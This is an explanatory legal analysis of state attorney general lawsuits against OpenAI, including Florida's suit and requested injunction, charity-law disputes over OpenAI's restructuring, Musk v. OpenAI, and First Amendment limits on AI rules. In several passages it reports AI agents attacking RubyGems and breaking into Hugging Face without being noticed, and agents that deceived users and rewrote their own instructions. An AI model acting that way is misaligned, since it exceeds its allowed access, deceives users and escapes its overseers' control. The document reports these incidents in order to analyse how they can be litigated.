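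In his *Complaint* (2026) against OpenAI, Florida Attorney General James Uthmeier alleges that tens of thousands of Floridians under 13 use ChatGPT. If a judge found one wilful violation for each of 20,000 children, the maximum penalty would be $200 million, or $10,000 per violation. Iowa allows up to $40,000 per violation, but its statute does not count repeated conduct as separate violations merely because it reached more than one person. The total penalty can therefore depend more on how a state counts violations than on the maximum for each one.

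Attorneys general can also demand documents before they sue, whereas a private plaintiff usually has to survive a motion to dismiss first. A coalition of them subpoenaed OpenAI on 12 June 2026, according to The Innovation Attorney's *OpenAI and the Multistate AG Investigation*. The subpoena reportedly covered advertising, health data, young and elderly users, and the models themselves (Catenaa's *OpenAI probed by US state AGs on wide range of topics*). Florida had another source of evidence, because its prosecutors had read the ChatGPT logs of the man accused of the Florida State University shooting before Uthmeier filed his civil suit.

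A state may also find it easier to get a preliminary order. Uthmeier argues that when a statute expressly provides for injunctions, the state must show a substantial likelihood of winning but not irreparable harm. Florida judges can excuse the state from posting a bond. The November plaintiffs in California lack these advantages. Even so, a judge asked to halt work worth billions of dollars will probably consider the cost.

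Letters from officials who can issue subpoenas get more attention. In December 2025, 42 attorneys general wrote to AI companies demanding better safeguards and more testing, and cited at least six deaths (ConsumerAffairs' *Attorneys general press AI companies over chatbot safety lapses*). Fifteen states later demanded answers from OpenAI about the Hugging Face break-in, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. Some attorneys general also supervise charities, which gives them separate authority over OpenAI's nonprofit parent.

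### How advocates reach an attorney general

Anyone can send a complaint to an attorney general's consumer division. A complaint is more useful if it identifies a victim in the state, includes the chat logs and names the statute the company may have broken. Advocates can also help by making evidence public. Uthmeier's court complaint discusses Adam Raine and Allan Brooks, whose cases were already in court, and cites a 2024 open letter from former employees of AI companies.

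Legal theories spread from one state to another. In February 2025, the National Association of Attorneys General published an analysis of how existing state laws apply to AI. Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* describes Kentucky's complaint as a template that other states could adapt to their own statutes. Iowa's complaint against OpenAI repeats Florida's description of ChatGPT as "a tool that feigns human compassion to collect their data". An advocate who helps one state draft a strong complaint may therefore influence the complaints of several others.

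Private lawyers often help states bring these suits. The firm Keller Postman signed Florida's complaint with the state's own lawyers. At least six of the eight states that sued OpenAI in October had previously used outside firms against technology companies, according to PYMNTS's *Eight States Bring Parallel Lawsuits Against OpenAI Over Safety Issues*. Firms in such cases commonly work for a share of the money recovered, so they may favor penalties over limits on AI development. Former officials such as Matthew Platkin, who ran an enforcement office before leading the November suit, can also help because they know how these offices choose their cases.

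Advocates who rely on a public enforcer give up control of the lawsuit's aims and timing. In June, Florida Attorney General James Uthmeier said he wanted OpenAI to pay and to add parental controls (Law360's *Florida AG Sues OpenAI, Says ChatGPT Is Aiding Violence*). He asked for limits on new models only in September, after the Hugging Face break-in. The advocates who most want those limits cannot stop him from giving them up in a settlement, or make him accept a settlement at all. Florida and New Mexico rejected an $18 billion settlement with Meta over child safety, according to Hindustan Times' *How Florida Took the Lead in Battling Big Tech*.

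### Florida v. OpenAI

Governor Ron DeSantis had wanted Florida to regulate AI, but the state's House of Representatives blocked his efforts, according to The Week's *Florida sues OpenAI, says ChatGPT harms kids*. Uthmeier could go to court without a legislative vote. He opened a criminal investigation of OpenAI in April 2026 over the university shooting and filed the civil suit on 1 June in Highlands County.

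The suit has ten counts. Four rely on the trade practices act and concern unfair, unconscionable and deceptive conduct, as well as the collection of children's data. The other six are for negligence, gross negligence, defective design, failure to warn, fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance. Nine of the ten also name Sam Altman personally. Uthmeier alleges that Altman chose which ChatGPT features to release and pushed out GPT-4o without enough safety review.

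Field reported that OpenAI argued in the private shooting suits that ChatGPT is not a product. That argument would help OpenAI less here, because the trade practices act covers services as well as goods.

Uthmeier raises human extinction in the design-defect count, where he weighs ChatGPT's dangers against its benefits. He alleges that the defendants themselves consider extinction possible, then turns to what he calls the more immediate dangers of self-harm and violence. He did not ask the court in June to control the development of new models.

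OpenAI moved the case to federal court because Uthmeier had cited the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA), a federal law that requires online services to get parental consent before collecting data from children under 13. Uthmeier had expected this and stated in the complaint that he was making no federal claim. On 10 July he asked Judge Aileen Cannon to return the case to state court and to make OpenAI pay the state's costs, according to WQCS's *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon* (2026).

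By 10 September the federal court had sent Florida's suit against OpenAI back to state court. Mealey's *Judge Sends Florida’s Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court* (2026) reported two grounds. First, a state consumer claim does not become federal merely because the state uses a violation of federal law to prove it. Second, complete preemption did not apply, since that requires a federal law so dominant that it turns a state claim into a federal one.

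The detour took most of the summer, but Florida had done worse in an earlier case against Meta, when it sued under COPPA itself. A federal judge ruled that such a claim generally belongs where the defendant is located (Bloomberg Government's *Florida AG Unable to Shift Meta Child Privacy Case to Home Turf*). Other states that want to stay in their own courts should borrow COPPA's standards without suing under COPPA, as Uthmeier did this time.

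### The request to control new models

On 28 September Uthmeier asked the state court for a temporary injunction. WPTV's *Florida Attorney General seeks emergency order to restrict ChatGPT* (2026) lists six requests. The most ambitious would stop OpenAI from developing new models without safeguards and approval from an independent third party. The others would require OpenAI to keep minors in Florida off ChatGPT, get parental consent before collecting younger children's data, and warn users of the risks at every login. They would also bar ChatGPT from using first-person language or prolonging conversations to keep people engaged.

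Uthmeier argues that the defendants have "publicly endorsed" the order and have asked the government to "tie them to the mast" (Stan, 2026, *Stop calling it safe*). He invited Altman to join the request for the order. The rhetoric is effective, but Altman has called for rules that bind the whole industry, and an executive can want such rules without admitting that his company broke Florida law.

Better evidence comes from Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who recently joined OpenAI's board. Writing about the risk of an irreversible loss of control, he said he did not think the company was "currently on track to reduce this risk to an acceptable level". Uthmeier also cites an attack in May by OpenAI's agents on RubyGems, a service for software developers. He says nobody traced the attack to the company for months. If he can prove that, it supports his demand for outside oversight, since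 a company cannot contain agents whose actions it has not noticed.

The motion has a procedural weakness. A temporary injunction normally protects a plaintiff's ability to obtain a similar final order, but the June complaint doesn't ask for independent approval of new models. The complaint also predates the Hugging Face break-in. Uthmeier can point to its standard closing request for any other relief the court thinks proper, but amending the complaint would be safer.

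The judge would also have to decide who counts as independent, what the reviewer must test, and whether OpenAI could appeal a refusal. Florida's rules require an injunction to describe the forbidden acts in reasonable detail. An order that named the reviewer and set out the tests might meet that requirement.

OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the company had on the previous Friday paused training its most capable models. It would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards in place", according to WLRN's *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI* (2026). Both sides therefore accept that training should wait for better safeguards, but OpenAI wants to decide itself when they are good enough.

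The judge had not ruled by 18 November (Digital Policy Alert, *Florida Attorney General lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive officer*, 2026). Uthmeier's record in similar cases is mixed. In August 2025 a federal judge refused him a temporary injunction against Snap because the state law he was enforcing was probably unconstitutional (Bloomberg Government, *Florida Bid to Ban Kids From Snapchat Blocked by Federal Court*, 2025). In October 2026 he won a ruling that allowed a social media ban for minors. A Florida appeal court then let his child-safety suit against Meta continue, but only because Meta had not shown that it would suffer irreparable harm (Bolado, *Fla. Court Says Meta Can't Dodge Child Safety Suit*, 2026).

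### Whether Florida law reaches San Francisco

A court with jurisdiction over a company can order it to change what it does elsewhere, but it is much less certain that a Florida consumer statute authorises an order about research in California.

The trade practices act governs "trade or commerce", which it defines as advertising, offering or providing a good, a service or any "thing of value, wherever situated". Uthmeier could rely on "wherever situated", but the phrase more naturally describes where the thing is than where the company acts. The definition also concerns dealings with customers, so it is hard to apply to training a model that only OpenAI's staff can use. Uthmeier's best reply is that today's internal model is the next version of ChatGPT, so careless development is part of providing an unsafe service.

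Florida case law offers the state's attorney general, James Uthmeier, limited help in changing OpenAI's practices outside the state. In *Millennium Communications v. Office of the Attorney General* (2000), an appeal court let the state investigate a business whose customers all lived elsewhere, because the business operated in Florida. OpenAI, by contrast, is based elsewhere and has customers in Florida. In his complaint, Uthmeier also says he wants to stop the company's practices "in the State of Florida". And in *BMW v. Gore* (1996), the US Supreme Court said that a state may not punish a company in order to change conduct that is lawful in other states.

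Public nuisance law may reach further. In *Georgia v. Tennessee Copper* (1907), Georgia won a Supreme Court case against smelters in Tennessee whose fumes were destroying its forests and crops. But the fumes had already reached Georgia, and the Court did not apply a Georgia consumer statute. Uthmeier could use that reasoning more easily if he found a computer in Florida that OpenAI's agents had attacked.

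His case would be stronger if he limited the order to sales. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court let California ban the sale of pork from closely confined pigs, although most of the farms were in other states. Florida might similarly bar OpenAI from offering Floridians any model that no independent body had checked. OpenAI could then get its models checked or give up millions of users. However, it could still train and test unchecked models internally, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face were running in an internal test. A sales order is therefore the most likely to survive an appeal, but it would not address the danger that most worries advocates focused on catastrophe. California's attorney general has an advantage in restricting internal work, because OpenAI is based in his state.

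### The eight suits of October

On 14 October the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own state's courts. Arizona's Kris Mayes is a Democrat and the other seven are Republicans. All eight allege that OpenAI misled users about ChatGPT's safety and created a public nuisance. They want civil penalties, damages and changes to the chatbot (CNA's *Eight US states sue OpenAI, claiming ChatGPT harms young users*). They also want the profits OpenAI made from young users who came to harm (Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026)).

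The complaints cover much more than chatbots. Kansas Attorney General Kris Kobach describes AI agents that hacked companies, coordinated lies to their users and wrote themselves new instructions. Common Dreams' *State AGs Sue ChatGPT Maker OpenAI* quotes one state's allegation of "a plausible threat of civilizational collapse".

The states would let OpenAI develop a self-improving model only if it is aligned with human values, but no accepted test can show this, and people disagree about which values should count. A strict reading of the condition would therefore amount to a ban, while a loose one would let OpenAI certify its own models. Florida's demand for outside approval is easier to enforce because a judge can check whether a named reviewer signed off.

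The states' campaign against Meta was much larger than the one against OpenAI. In October 2023, 33 states filed one federal complaint over harm to young users of Facebook and Instagram, and eight more states and the District of Columbia sued separately. The eight states that jointly sued OpenAI have a combined population about the size of Florida's. California's suit in November brought the number of states suing OpenAI to at least ten, with roughly a quarter of the American population.

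A joint complaint lets states share lawyers and evidence, but it also exposes them all to one judge's mistakes. The states suing OpenAI have to pay for separate cases, and a win in Montana does not bind a judge in Nebraska, but OpenAI cannot end the litigation with a single successful motion. The Meta plaintiffs mainly wanted changes to products people were already using, and they still waited almost three years for the company's settlement in August 2026. At that pace, the October suits would last until 2029.

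### Elections, children and conflicting orders

Critics can fairly ask whether these cases are meant to win votes. Uthmeier, whom DeSantis appointed in 2025, filed his motion five weeks before his first election. He had already announced several "headline-grabbing" investigations, including one of an alleged "climate cartel", according to Kiowa County Press' *TikTok wants state's suit dismissed*. The other eight attorneys general sued less than three weeks before election day.

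An electoral motive is a reason to doubt that the suits will last, but it does not make their allegations false, and voters elect attorneys general partly to act on public concerns. Democrats won the attorney general's offices in Iowa and Kansas in November, so new officials will inherit two of the eight cases and may continue, narrow or drop them. Advocates who want the demand about self-improving models to survive should brief the new officials before they review the files.

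A second complaint is that child-safety cases are being used to bring claims about catastrophe. Evidence that ChatGPT harmed a teenager does not show that a court should control the next model, and a judge could grant all the protections for children while rejecting the limits on development. The deception claims are especially poorly suited to catastrophic risk, because telling every user plainly that OpenAI's technology might kill everyone would end the deception without removing the danger.

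The attorneys general can reply that both sets of claims concern a company releasing systems it does not fully understand, and that a judge can separate the remedies. Combining the claims also helps advocates, because if the child-safety claims survive a motion to dismiss, the states may obtain internal safety records that bear on both dangers. But OpenAI can then offer age checks and money, which are popular with voters, if the states drop the limits on development.

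Companies also fear conflicting orders. Donald Trump's executive order of December 2025 called for one national standard and "not 50 discordant state ones". Judges in different states could easily disagree about what counts as an aligned model, and no procedure lets state courts combine cases across state lines. But most differences would be in strictness, and a company can usually satisfy several orders by obeying the strictest. Orders could still contradict each other, for instance if one state required age checks using identity documents and another forbade the company to collect them. OpenAI could ask the states to negotiate a common settlement, which would give it the consistency it says it wants.

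### The Federal Trade Commission

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a national ban on unfair and deceptive practices, so it could avoid the problems of state borders and conflicting orders. Private groups cannot sue under its statute, but they can petition the agency. In March 2023 the Center for AI and Digital Policy, an advocacy group, asked the FTC to investigate OpenAI and halt further commercial releases of GPT-4. The FTC opened an investigation that year, but the releases continued. It began an inquiry into chatbots' effects on children in September 2025, and an FTC official confirmed to Reuters on 30 September 2026 that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. The president appoints the commissioners, and the Trump administration prefers light regulation of AI, so advocates have less reason to expect limits on development from the FTC than from the states.

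## Using charity law against OpenAI's restructuring

OpenAI began as a charity, and a charity still controls it. This gave its critics a legal route they lack against Google or Meta. The nonprofit's certificate of incorporation commits it to ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity, and rules out private gain. OpenAI defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work.

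A charity's directors cannot simply exchange its purpose for another good cause. In *Oberly v. Kirby* (1991), Delaware's Supreme Court held that people who control a charity with a limited purpose have a special duty to advance that purpose and protect the charity's assets. So when OpenAI proposed in December 2024 to end its nonprofit's control of the business, opponents could argue that a charity with OpenAI's mission should not give up control of a leading AI developer at any price. They did not have to prove that OpenAI's models were dangerous.

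### Who can enforce a charity's purpose

A charity has no shareholders who can sue its directors, and OpenAI's intended beneficiaries are everyone, so state law relies mainly on attorneys general to hold directors to account. OpenAI is a Delaware corporation, and the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) explains that Attorney General Kathy Jennings represents the charity's beneficiaries, "all of humanity". California Attorney General Rob Bonta supervises charities that do business or hold assets in his state, including those incorporated in other states.

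A few people besides the attorney general can sue. In *Holt v. College of Osteopathic Physicians* (1964), California's Supreme Court let a charity's trustees and anyone else with a "sufficient special interest" bring a case. The court wanted to supplement the attorney general's power without exposing charities to harassing suits from the general public. As in public nuisance law, a fear that everyone shares does not count as a special interest.

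Whether donors can sue is less clear. Older authorities generally said they could not, but in 2005 a Californian appeal court let a foundation sue UCLA over the terms of a professorship the foundation had endowed. An influential legal treatise, the *Restatement (Third) of Trusts*, now says that the person who creates a charitable trust may enforce it. Elon Musk, who gave OpenAI about $38 million, could therefore try to sue. Most safety advocates could only petition the attorneys general or file briefs in his case.

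### From the 2024 plan to the May reversal

Since 2019 OpenAI had run its business through a subsidiary that the nonprofit fully controlled. The subsidiary's operating agreement put the nonprofit's mission ahead of profit and capped what investors could earn, with anything above the cap going to the nonprofit. Under the December 2024 plan, the subsidiary would become a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors balance shareholders' returns against a stated public benefit. It would run the business, while the nonprofit held shares in it and funded charitable work in health care, education and science.

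OpenAI said it needed a conventional structure to compete for staff and capital. Investors in its latest funding rounds had insisted on terms that let them back out of some commitments, or take their money back with interest, if OpenAI did not simplify its structure.

Within days of the announcement, Encode asked to file an amicus brief supporting Musk's request for an injunction. It argued that if AGI really was close, the public had a strong interest in leaving it with a charity legally bound to put safety first. On 11 April 2025, twelve former OpenAI employees asked to file their own brief in the same case. They could describe how OpenAI's leaders had used the nonprofit structure to recruit and reassure staff.

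Other groups went directly to the attorneys general. More than 50 Californian labour and nonprofit organisations petitioned Bonta that April, according to KQED's *Calls Grow for OpenAI to Make Good on Its Promises*. They were mainly worried about charitable assets being diverted to private profit. Public Citizen argued that the for-profit business already controlled the nonprofit in practice, so the nonprofit could not negotiate fairly for itself.

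The Not For Private Gain campaign made the most detailed case. Page Hedley, a former OpenAI employee, organised it with lawyers and advocates from Encode and LASST. More than 30 people signed the campaign's *An Open Letter* (2025), including the Nobel laureates Geoffrey Hinton, Oliver Hart and Joseph Stiglitz. They compared the plan to a nuclear-safety charity selling control of the Manhattan Project in 1943 to pay for other good works. They also anticipated OpenAI's reply that humanity would be better off if the company reached AGI first. They wrote that OpenAI's main claim to be more trustworthy than its rivals was its legal duty to the public, and that the plan would remove this duty.

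On 5 May OpenAI reversed its decision and said the nonprofit would keep control. Lawfare quotes OpenAI's explanation that it had heard from civic leaders, and the company also cited discussions with both attorneys general. But OpenAI did not define control, and it confirmed that it would abolish the profit caps.

Hedley and colleagues followed up a week later with Not For Private Gain (2025), which warned that the nonprofit's power to elect the company's directors would not be enough, because those directors would still have to balance the mission against shareholders' interests. If the nonprofit dismissed them for choosing profit, their replacements would have the same duty. In Delaware, only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue to enforce the public benefit, and the campaigners knew of no reported case in which any had done so. They asked the attorneys general to write a primary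 duty to the mission into the new company's certificate, and to require either strong powers for the nonprofit or another means of enforcement.

OpenAI defended the revised plan in a 13-page letter to Bonta on 15 May, *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025). Its lawyers wrote that the labour and nonprofit groups' petition contained "serious misconceptions". The newsletter Obsolete, which obtained the letter, concluded that OpenAI most feared anything that would slow its fundraising.

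### The terms of October 2025

Jennings and Bonta announced on 28 October 2025 that they would not object to a revised restructuring. Bonta's conditions are in a contract, the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), and Jennings obtained very similar commitments.

On safety and security issues, the company's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The nonprofit keeps a Safety and Security Committee, which oversees how OpenAI develops and deploys models. The committee can require measures to reduce a risk, up to halting a model's release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release. Its chair, initially the computer scientist Zico Kolter, cannot be a director of the company but can attend its board meetings.

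The nonprofit alone appoints the company's directors, and it can also remove them. Any change to the company's mission or sale of the business requires the nonprofit's approval. At least two of the nonprofit's directors, including Kolter, must be off the company's board within a year.

OpenAI must give Bonta 21 days' notice before the nonprofit consents to a change of control, a change of mission, or a reduction of its own special voting rights. Bonta can hire experts at OpenAI's expense to review such a change. Senior executives must be available to meet his office every quarter, and the company must report publicly on its mission at least once a year. San Francisco Superior Court decides any dispute over the agreement.

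| What campaigners asked for | What the attorneys general obtained |
|---|---|
| A duty to put the mission above profit in every decision | That duty for safety and security; elsewhere directors may weigh profit |
| Nonprofit powers at least equal to those it held before | Power to appoint and remove directors, and approval rights over safety |
| Profit caps, with the excess going to the nonprofit | No caps; a 26 per cent stake, then worth about $130 billion, and a right to more shares if the company's share value rises tenfold within 15 years |
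| Nonprofit ownership of AGI | No such right |
| The pledge to stop competing with, and assist, a safety-conscious project close to AGI | The company adopts the charter that contains the pledge, but not in its certificate |
| A board majority with no personal interest in the business | A majority of independent directors, with the company's board judging who is independent |
| Enforcement by attorneys general, directors and others with a special interest | Enforcement by the attorneys general; no new right for outsiders |

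Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) called the result a substantial improvement on the original plan, but still contrary to the charity's mission. It identified several weaknesses. Apart from Kolter, the same people sat on both boards. Other shareholders could remove the company's directors by a two-thirds vote, although no more than a third of the board in any year. An unpublished document from September 2024 defined the safety committee's powers. The nonprofit's right to extra shares gave it a financial reason to favour speed.

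Robert Weissman of Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory", because it had never imposed its values on the business. He gave too little weight to a duty that an attorney general can enforce in court. But the nonprofit's power to appoint directors comes from a special class of shares, and Bonta's agreement leaves its board free to give up those shares. Bonta would probably receive notice, since this would change who controls the company, but he could not veto it and would have to ask a judge to intervene.

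### Musk v. OpenAI

Musk helped found OpenAI and left its board in 2018. By the time he sued it in California state court in February 2024, he owned a competitor, xAI. He withdrew that case and filed a new one in federal court in August. He alleged that Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had promised to keep OpenAI a nonprofit and then enriched themselves through its business.

Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused Musk a preliminary injunction in March 2025, calling it a toss-up whether his gifts had created a charitable trust. He had no formal gift agreement, so he had to prove the terms from emails and conversations. She thought the claim serious enough to offer an early trial, because of the "potential for harm if a conversion contrary to law occurred", as quoted in Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*. The trial did not begin until spring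 2026, after OpenAI had completed the restructuring.

OpenAI (2025) tried to end the case before trial with a motion for summary judgment, arguing that a donor cannot enforce a charitable trust and that Musk had in any case given most of the money through intermediaries. Gonzalez Rogers rejected the motion in January 2026 (FindLaw, *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*). She held that a donor who creates a charitable trust has a special interest in it. Other judges do not have to follow her ruling, but future donors can cite its reasoning.

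The ruling also made public much of what Musk's lawyers had found in discovery. In November 2017, around the time OpenAI's leaders assured Musk that they supported the nonprofit, Brockman wrote in his private notes that they could not say they were committed to it. He added that if they became a for-profit three months later, "then it was a lie". He also thought it would be wrong "to steal the non-profit from" Musk. In 2018 Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, wondered whether OpenAI's big donors knew of its commercial plans. After creating the for-profit subsidiary in 2019, OpenAI moved all its employees and "substantially all" of its intellectual property into it.

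Other documents helped OpenAI. Musk proposed in 2017 that OpenAI attach itself to Tesla, his car company. Altman sent him draft terms for the for-profit subsidiary in August 2018 and a draft announcement in March 2019. In September 2020 Musk wrote publicly that Microsoft had essentially captured OpenAI. Musk said he had not understood the full extent of the change until 2023, and Gonzalez Rogers found no evidence that Altman had told him about the transfer of assets.

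The trial lasted three weeks. Musk wanted the defendants to pay more than $130 billion to OpenAI's nonprofit, and he wanted the judge to remove Altman and Brockman and undo the restructuring (Gold and Delouya (2026), in *Musk loses case against OpenAI*). On 18 May 2026 a nine-member advisory jury took less than two hours to decide unanimously that he had sued too late. Gonzalez Rogers adopted the finding and dismissed his claims.

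Musk had three years to sue for breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment, according to The Free Press Journal's *The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits*. Counting back from August 2024, when he sued, gives cut-off dates of August 2021 and August 2022. International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026) gives a third date, November 2021, which fits the claim against Microsoft because Musk added the company to the case in November 2024.

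The verdict form shows that the jurors answered only the questions about timing (The Decoder, 2026). They did not decide whether a charitable trust existed or whether anyone had breached it. Two law professors, Daniel Hemel and John Coates, had testified that they saw nothing wrong with the for-profit arm, and Coates said it had generated roughly $200 billion in value for the nonprofit (CBS News' *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*). The court did not rule on whether the for-profit arm was proper either. Musk was right that he had lost on timing, but time limits protect defendants from having to defend old decisions after others have relied on them, and investors had put billions of dollars into OpenAI by the time he sued.

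The loss does not bind Jennings or Bonta, who were not parties. California generally gives its attorney general ten years to bring a charity case, so Bonta could in principle challenge the 2019 transfer until 2029. He is unlikely to do so because he agreed not to object to the 2025 restructuring.

Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit. Gonzalez Rogers suggested he would have difficulty, according to Fortune (2026), and appeal judges rarely overturn findings about what a person knew and when. xAI was also pursuing an appeal against OpenAI in the same court that summer, in a separate case about trade secrets. Donors who want to avoid Musk's problems could put their conditions in writing when they give, and see a lawyer as soon as the charity proposes a for-profit arm.

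### The subpoenas to OpenAI's critics

OpenAI also used discovery in Musk's case to seek information from the campaigners. In August 2025 a sheriff's deputy delivered a subpoena to the home of Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel. Calvin, who had signed the Not For Private Gain letters, said in October that OpenAI wanted his private communications with legislators, students and former OpenAI employees. Some of the requests concerned SB 53, which Encode was then sponsoring. Tyler Johnston, who runs the Midas Project, said OpenAI had asked him for a list of everyone he had spoken to about the restructuring, including journalists and congressional offices.

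Both men denied that Musk funded them and accused OpenAI of trying to intimidate its critics. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that Encode's support for Musk in court raised fair questions about who was funding its work and whether Musk was involved. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, said publicly that the subpoenas did not seem great and that he might be risking his career by saying so.

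Kwon's explanation justifies some of the requests. Musk was a competitor with an obvious reason to finance OpenAI's opponents, and a group that files a brief supporting one side can expect questions about its ties to that side. But Encode's conversations with legislators about SB 53 had little to do with whether OpenAI had broken a promise to Musk in 2017. Johnston's contacts with reporters would reveal more about his campaign than about his funding. Even a group with nothing to hide must pay a lawyer to object to such requests, and its sources may stop talking to it. Advocates who plan to file a brief should budget for responding to a subpoena and keep clear records of their donors.

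### Why OpenAI gave ground

The advocates were only one influence on OpenAI. Jennings began her review on 9 October 2024, more than two months before Encode's brief and six months before the first Not For Private Gain letter. She credits "engagement and prompting" by herself and Bonta for the May reversal. Both officials also had their own concerns, and in September 2025, during the review, they warned OpenAI about ChatGPT's safety for children and teenagers (AP News, *California and Delaware AGs warn OpenAI over ChatGPT safety*, 2025).

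Investors wanted less nonprofit control, but their push for a quick restructuring gave the attorneys general more bargaining power. SoftBank, a Japanese investor, could cut a planned $40 billion investment to $20 billion if OpenAI did not finish restructuring by the end of 2025. A lawsuit by either attorney general could have delayed the restructuring past that date, so OpenAI had a strong financial reason to settle even if it expected to win.

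Keeping the nonprofit in charge also had advantages for OpenAI's management. The Financial Times reported in February 2025 that the company was considering special voting rights for the nonprofit, partly to fend off a hostile takeover by Musk. The campaigners acknowledged in a note to their November statement that if most directors were loyal to the company, the power to appoint its board would mainly protect those directors from large shareholders such as Microsoft.

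The duty to consider only the mission in safety decisions is better evidence of the campaign's influence. The campaigners asked for a mission-first duty in the company's certificate on 12 May, a week after OpenAI announced a plan with no such provision. The attorneys general obtained a narrower version in October. Their own lawyers could have thought of it, and neither office has said where the idea came from. But while the officials were deciding what to demand, the campaigners publicly explained why voting control would fail without such a duty.

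The advocates probably improved the terms of OpenAI's retreat, though they probably did not cause it on their own. They had the most influence where they gave officials with real power a specific clause to insist on, and the least where a demand would have cost investors directly, as with the profit caps and the ownership of AGI.

### Whether anyone has enforced the terms

As of early December 2026, neither attorney general appears to have gone to court over the October agreements. When Bonta sued OpenAI in November over the Hugging Face break-in, he relied on consumer and nuisance law. Those claims are probably easier to prove than a charity claim, which would require him to show that the nonprofit's directors had failed in their duties.

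The break-in also showed that the safety committee's best-known power, halting a release, does not stop internal tests. But the committee can oversee testing too, because its authority covers the development of models as well as their deployment. Bonta or Jennings could ask whether the committee knew about the early-July restart of testing that LASST describes and, if its members approved it, what they considered. Bonta could ask executives these questions at a quarterly meeting without filing a suit.

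OpenAI has since paused training and held back a model. Public accounts describe both as the company's own decisions, so these actions are weak evidence that the nonprofit used its powers. The deadline for appointing a second director who serves only on the nonprofit's board passed on 28 October 2026. Paul Christiano's appointment would meet that requirement only if he stays off the company's board.

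Advocates cannot enforce any of this themselves, because the agreement gives rights only to the attorney general and OpenAI. They can check the board lists and the company's annual report against the terms, and report any breach to the two offices. They cannot repeat the strategy against the other leading developers, because no attorney general holds comparable power over those companies' missions. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation that no charity controls, and Google and Meta are ordinary companies.

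## Constitutional arguments for and against AI rules

Unlike charity law, a state AI law can bind Google and Meta as well as OpenAI. But any company the law burdens can ask a federal judge to strike it down, often before it takes effect. In the United States, constitutional arguments therefore matter mostly after advocates have won a rule, when courts decide whether it survives. In AI cases, developers and the Justice Department have relied on the Constitution at least as much as safety advocates, who usually take part as non-parties, filing briefs to defend a challenged law.

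### Whether code and chatbot output are speech

The First Amendment bars federal and state governments from abridging freedom of speech. If a law restricts speech because of its content, judges usually apply strict scrutiny, which few laws survive. The government must show that the law serves a compelling interest and that no less restrictive means would serve it. If a law regulates conduct and affects speech only incidentally, the government needs an important interest and a reasonably close fit between the law and that interest, and it often wins. Much of the argument is therefore about which test applies.

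Developers rely on the rule that computer code can be speech. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects encryption source code because programmers use code to exchange ideas. xAI argues that an AI model is itself protected expression, according to LexisNexis (2026). If judges agreed, a state that limited training would have to defend the limit as a restriction on speech.

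Regulators can cite *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), in which a US appeals court accepted that code was speech but upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs. The court reasoned that the order targeted what the program did rather than what it told a reader. A model's weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts, are harder to treat as expression than source code because no programmer can read them as an argument. Courts would probably judge a rule about containing a model during tests under the more lenient constitutional standard for rules that target function rather than expression.

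Whether the First Amendment protects chatbot output is a harder question. Developers can cite *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), in which the Supreme Court protected violent video games, and *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), in which it treated a platform's choices about which posts to show as expressive. They can also argue that users have a right to receive information even if a machine composed it. Their opponents reply that speech needs a speaker with something to express. In *Moody*, Justice Amy Coney Barrett doubted that a platform makes an expressive choice when it leaves the decision to an AI tool. Judge Conway took up that doubt in *Garcia* and wrote that the defendants had not explained why words strung together by a language model are speech. But she let Character.AI invoke its users' right to receive speech, so the company could have won the point later with a fuller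 argument if the case had not settled.

The Constitution must protect at least some AI output, because a state that banned chatbots from criticising its governor would plainly be censoring what its residents could read. But this protection would not defeat every safety rule. A state has a compelling interest in keeping people from getting instructions for a biological weapon, though it would have to write the rule narrowly.

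Vague demands about a model's values are more open to constitutional challenge than demands about specific behavior. The eight states that sued OpenAI in October want self-improving models to be aligned with human values, and OpenAI could argue that a state has no authority to dictate the views its models express. An order to prevent models from copying themselves to other people's computers would avoid that objection.

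### When a state may compel safety disclosures

Disclosure laws compel companies to speak, and supporters of AI safety laws want judges to review them under the lenient test from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). Under that test, a state may require businesses to disclose purely factual and uncontroversial information about their services if the requirement is reasonably related to a legitimate interest and not unduly burdensome. In *Zauderer*, the Supreme Court let Ohio require lawyers who advertised "no win, no fee" to mention that losing clients might still owe court costs.

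The Supreme Court refused to apply the *Zauderer* standard for compelled disclosures in *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018). California had required licensed pregnancy centres, many of them opposed to abortion, to post a notice about state-funded services that included abortion. The majority reasoned that the notice described the state's services, not the centres' own, and that abortion was a highly controversial subject, but it said it was not questioning health and safety warnings that courts had long accepted.

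*X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a case closer to AI, concerned provisions of a California law that required large social media companies to report whether and how they defined categories such as hate speech and extremism. The Ninth Circuit held that this probably forced companies to express opinions on contested political questions, applied strict scrutiny and ruled for X. California later agreed in a settlement not to enforce those provisions.

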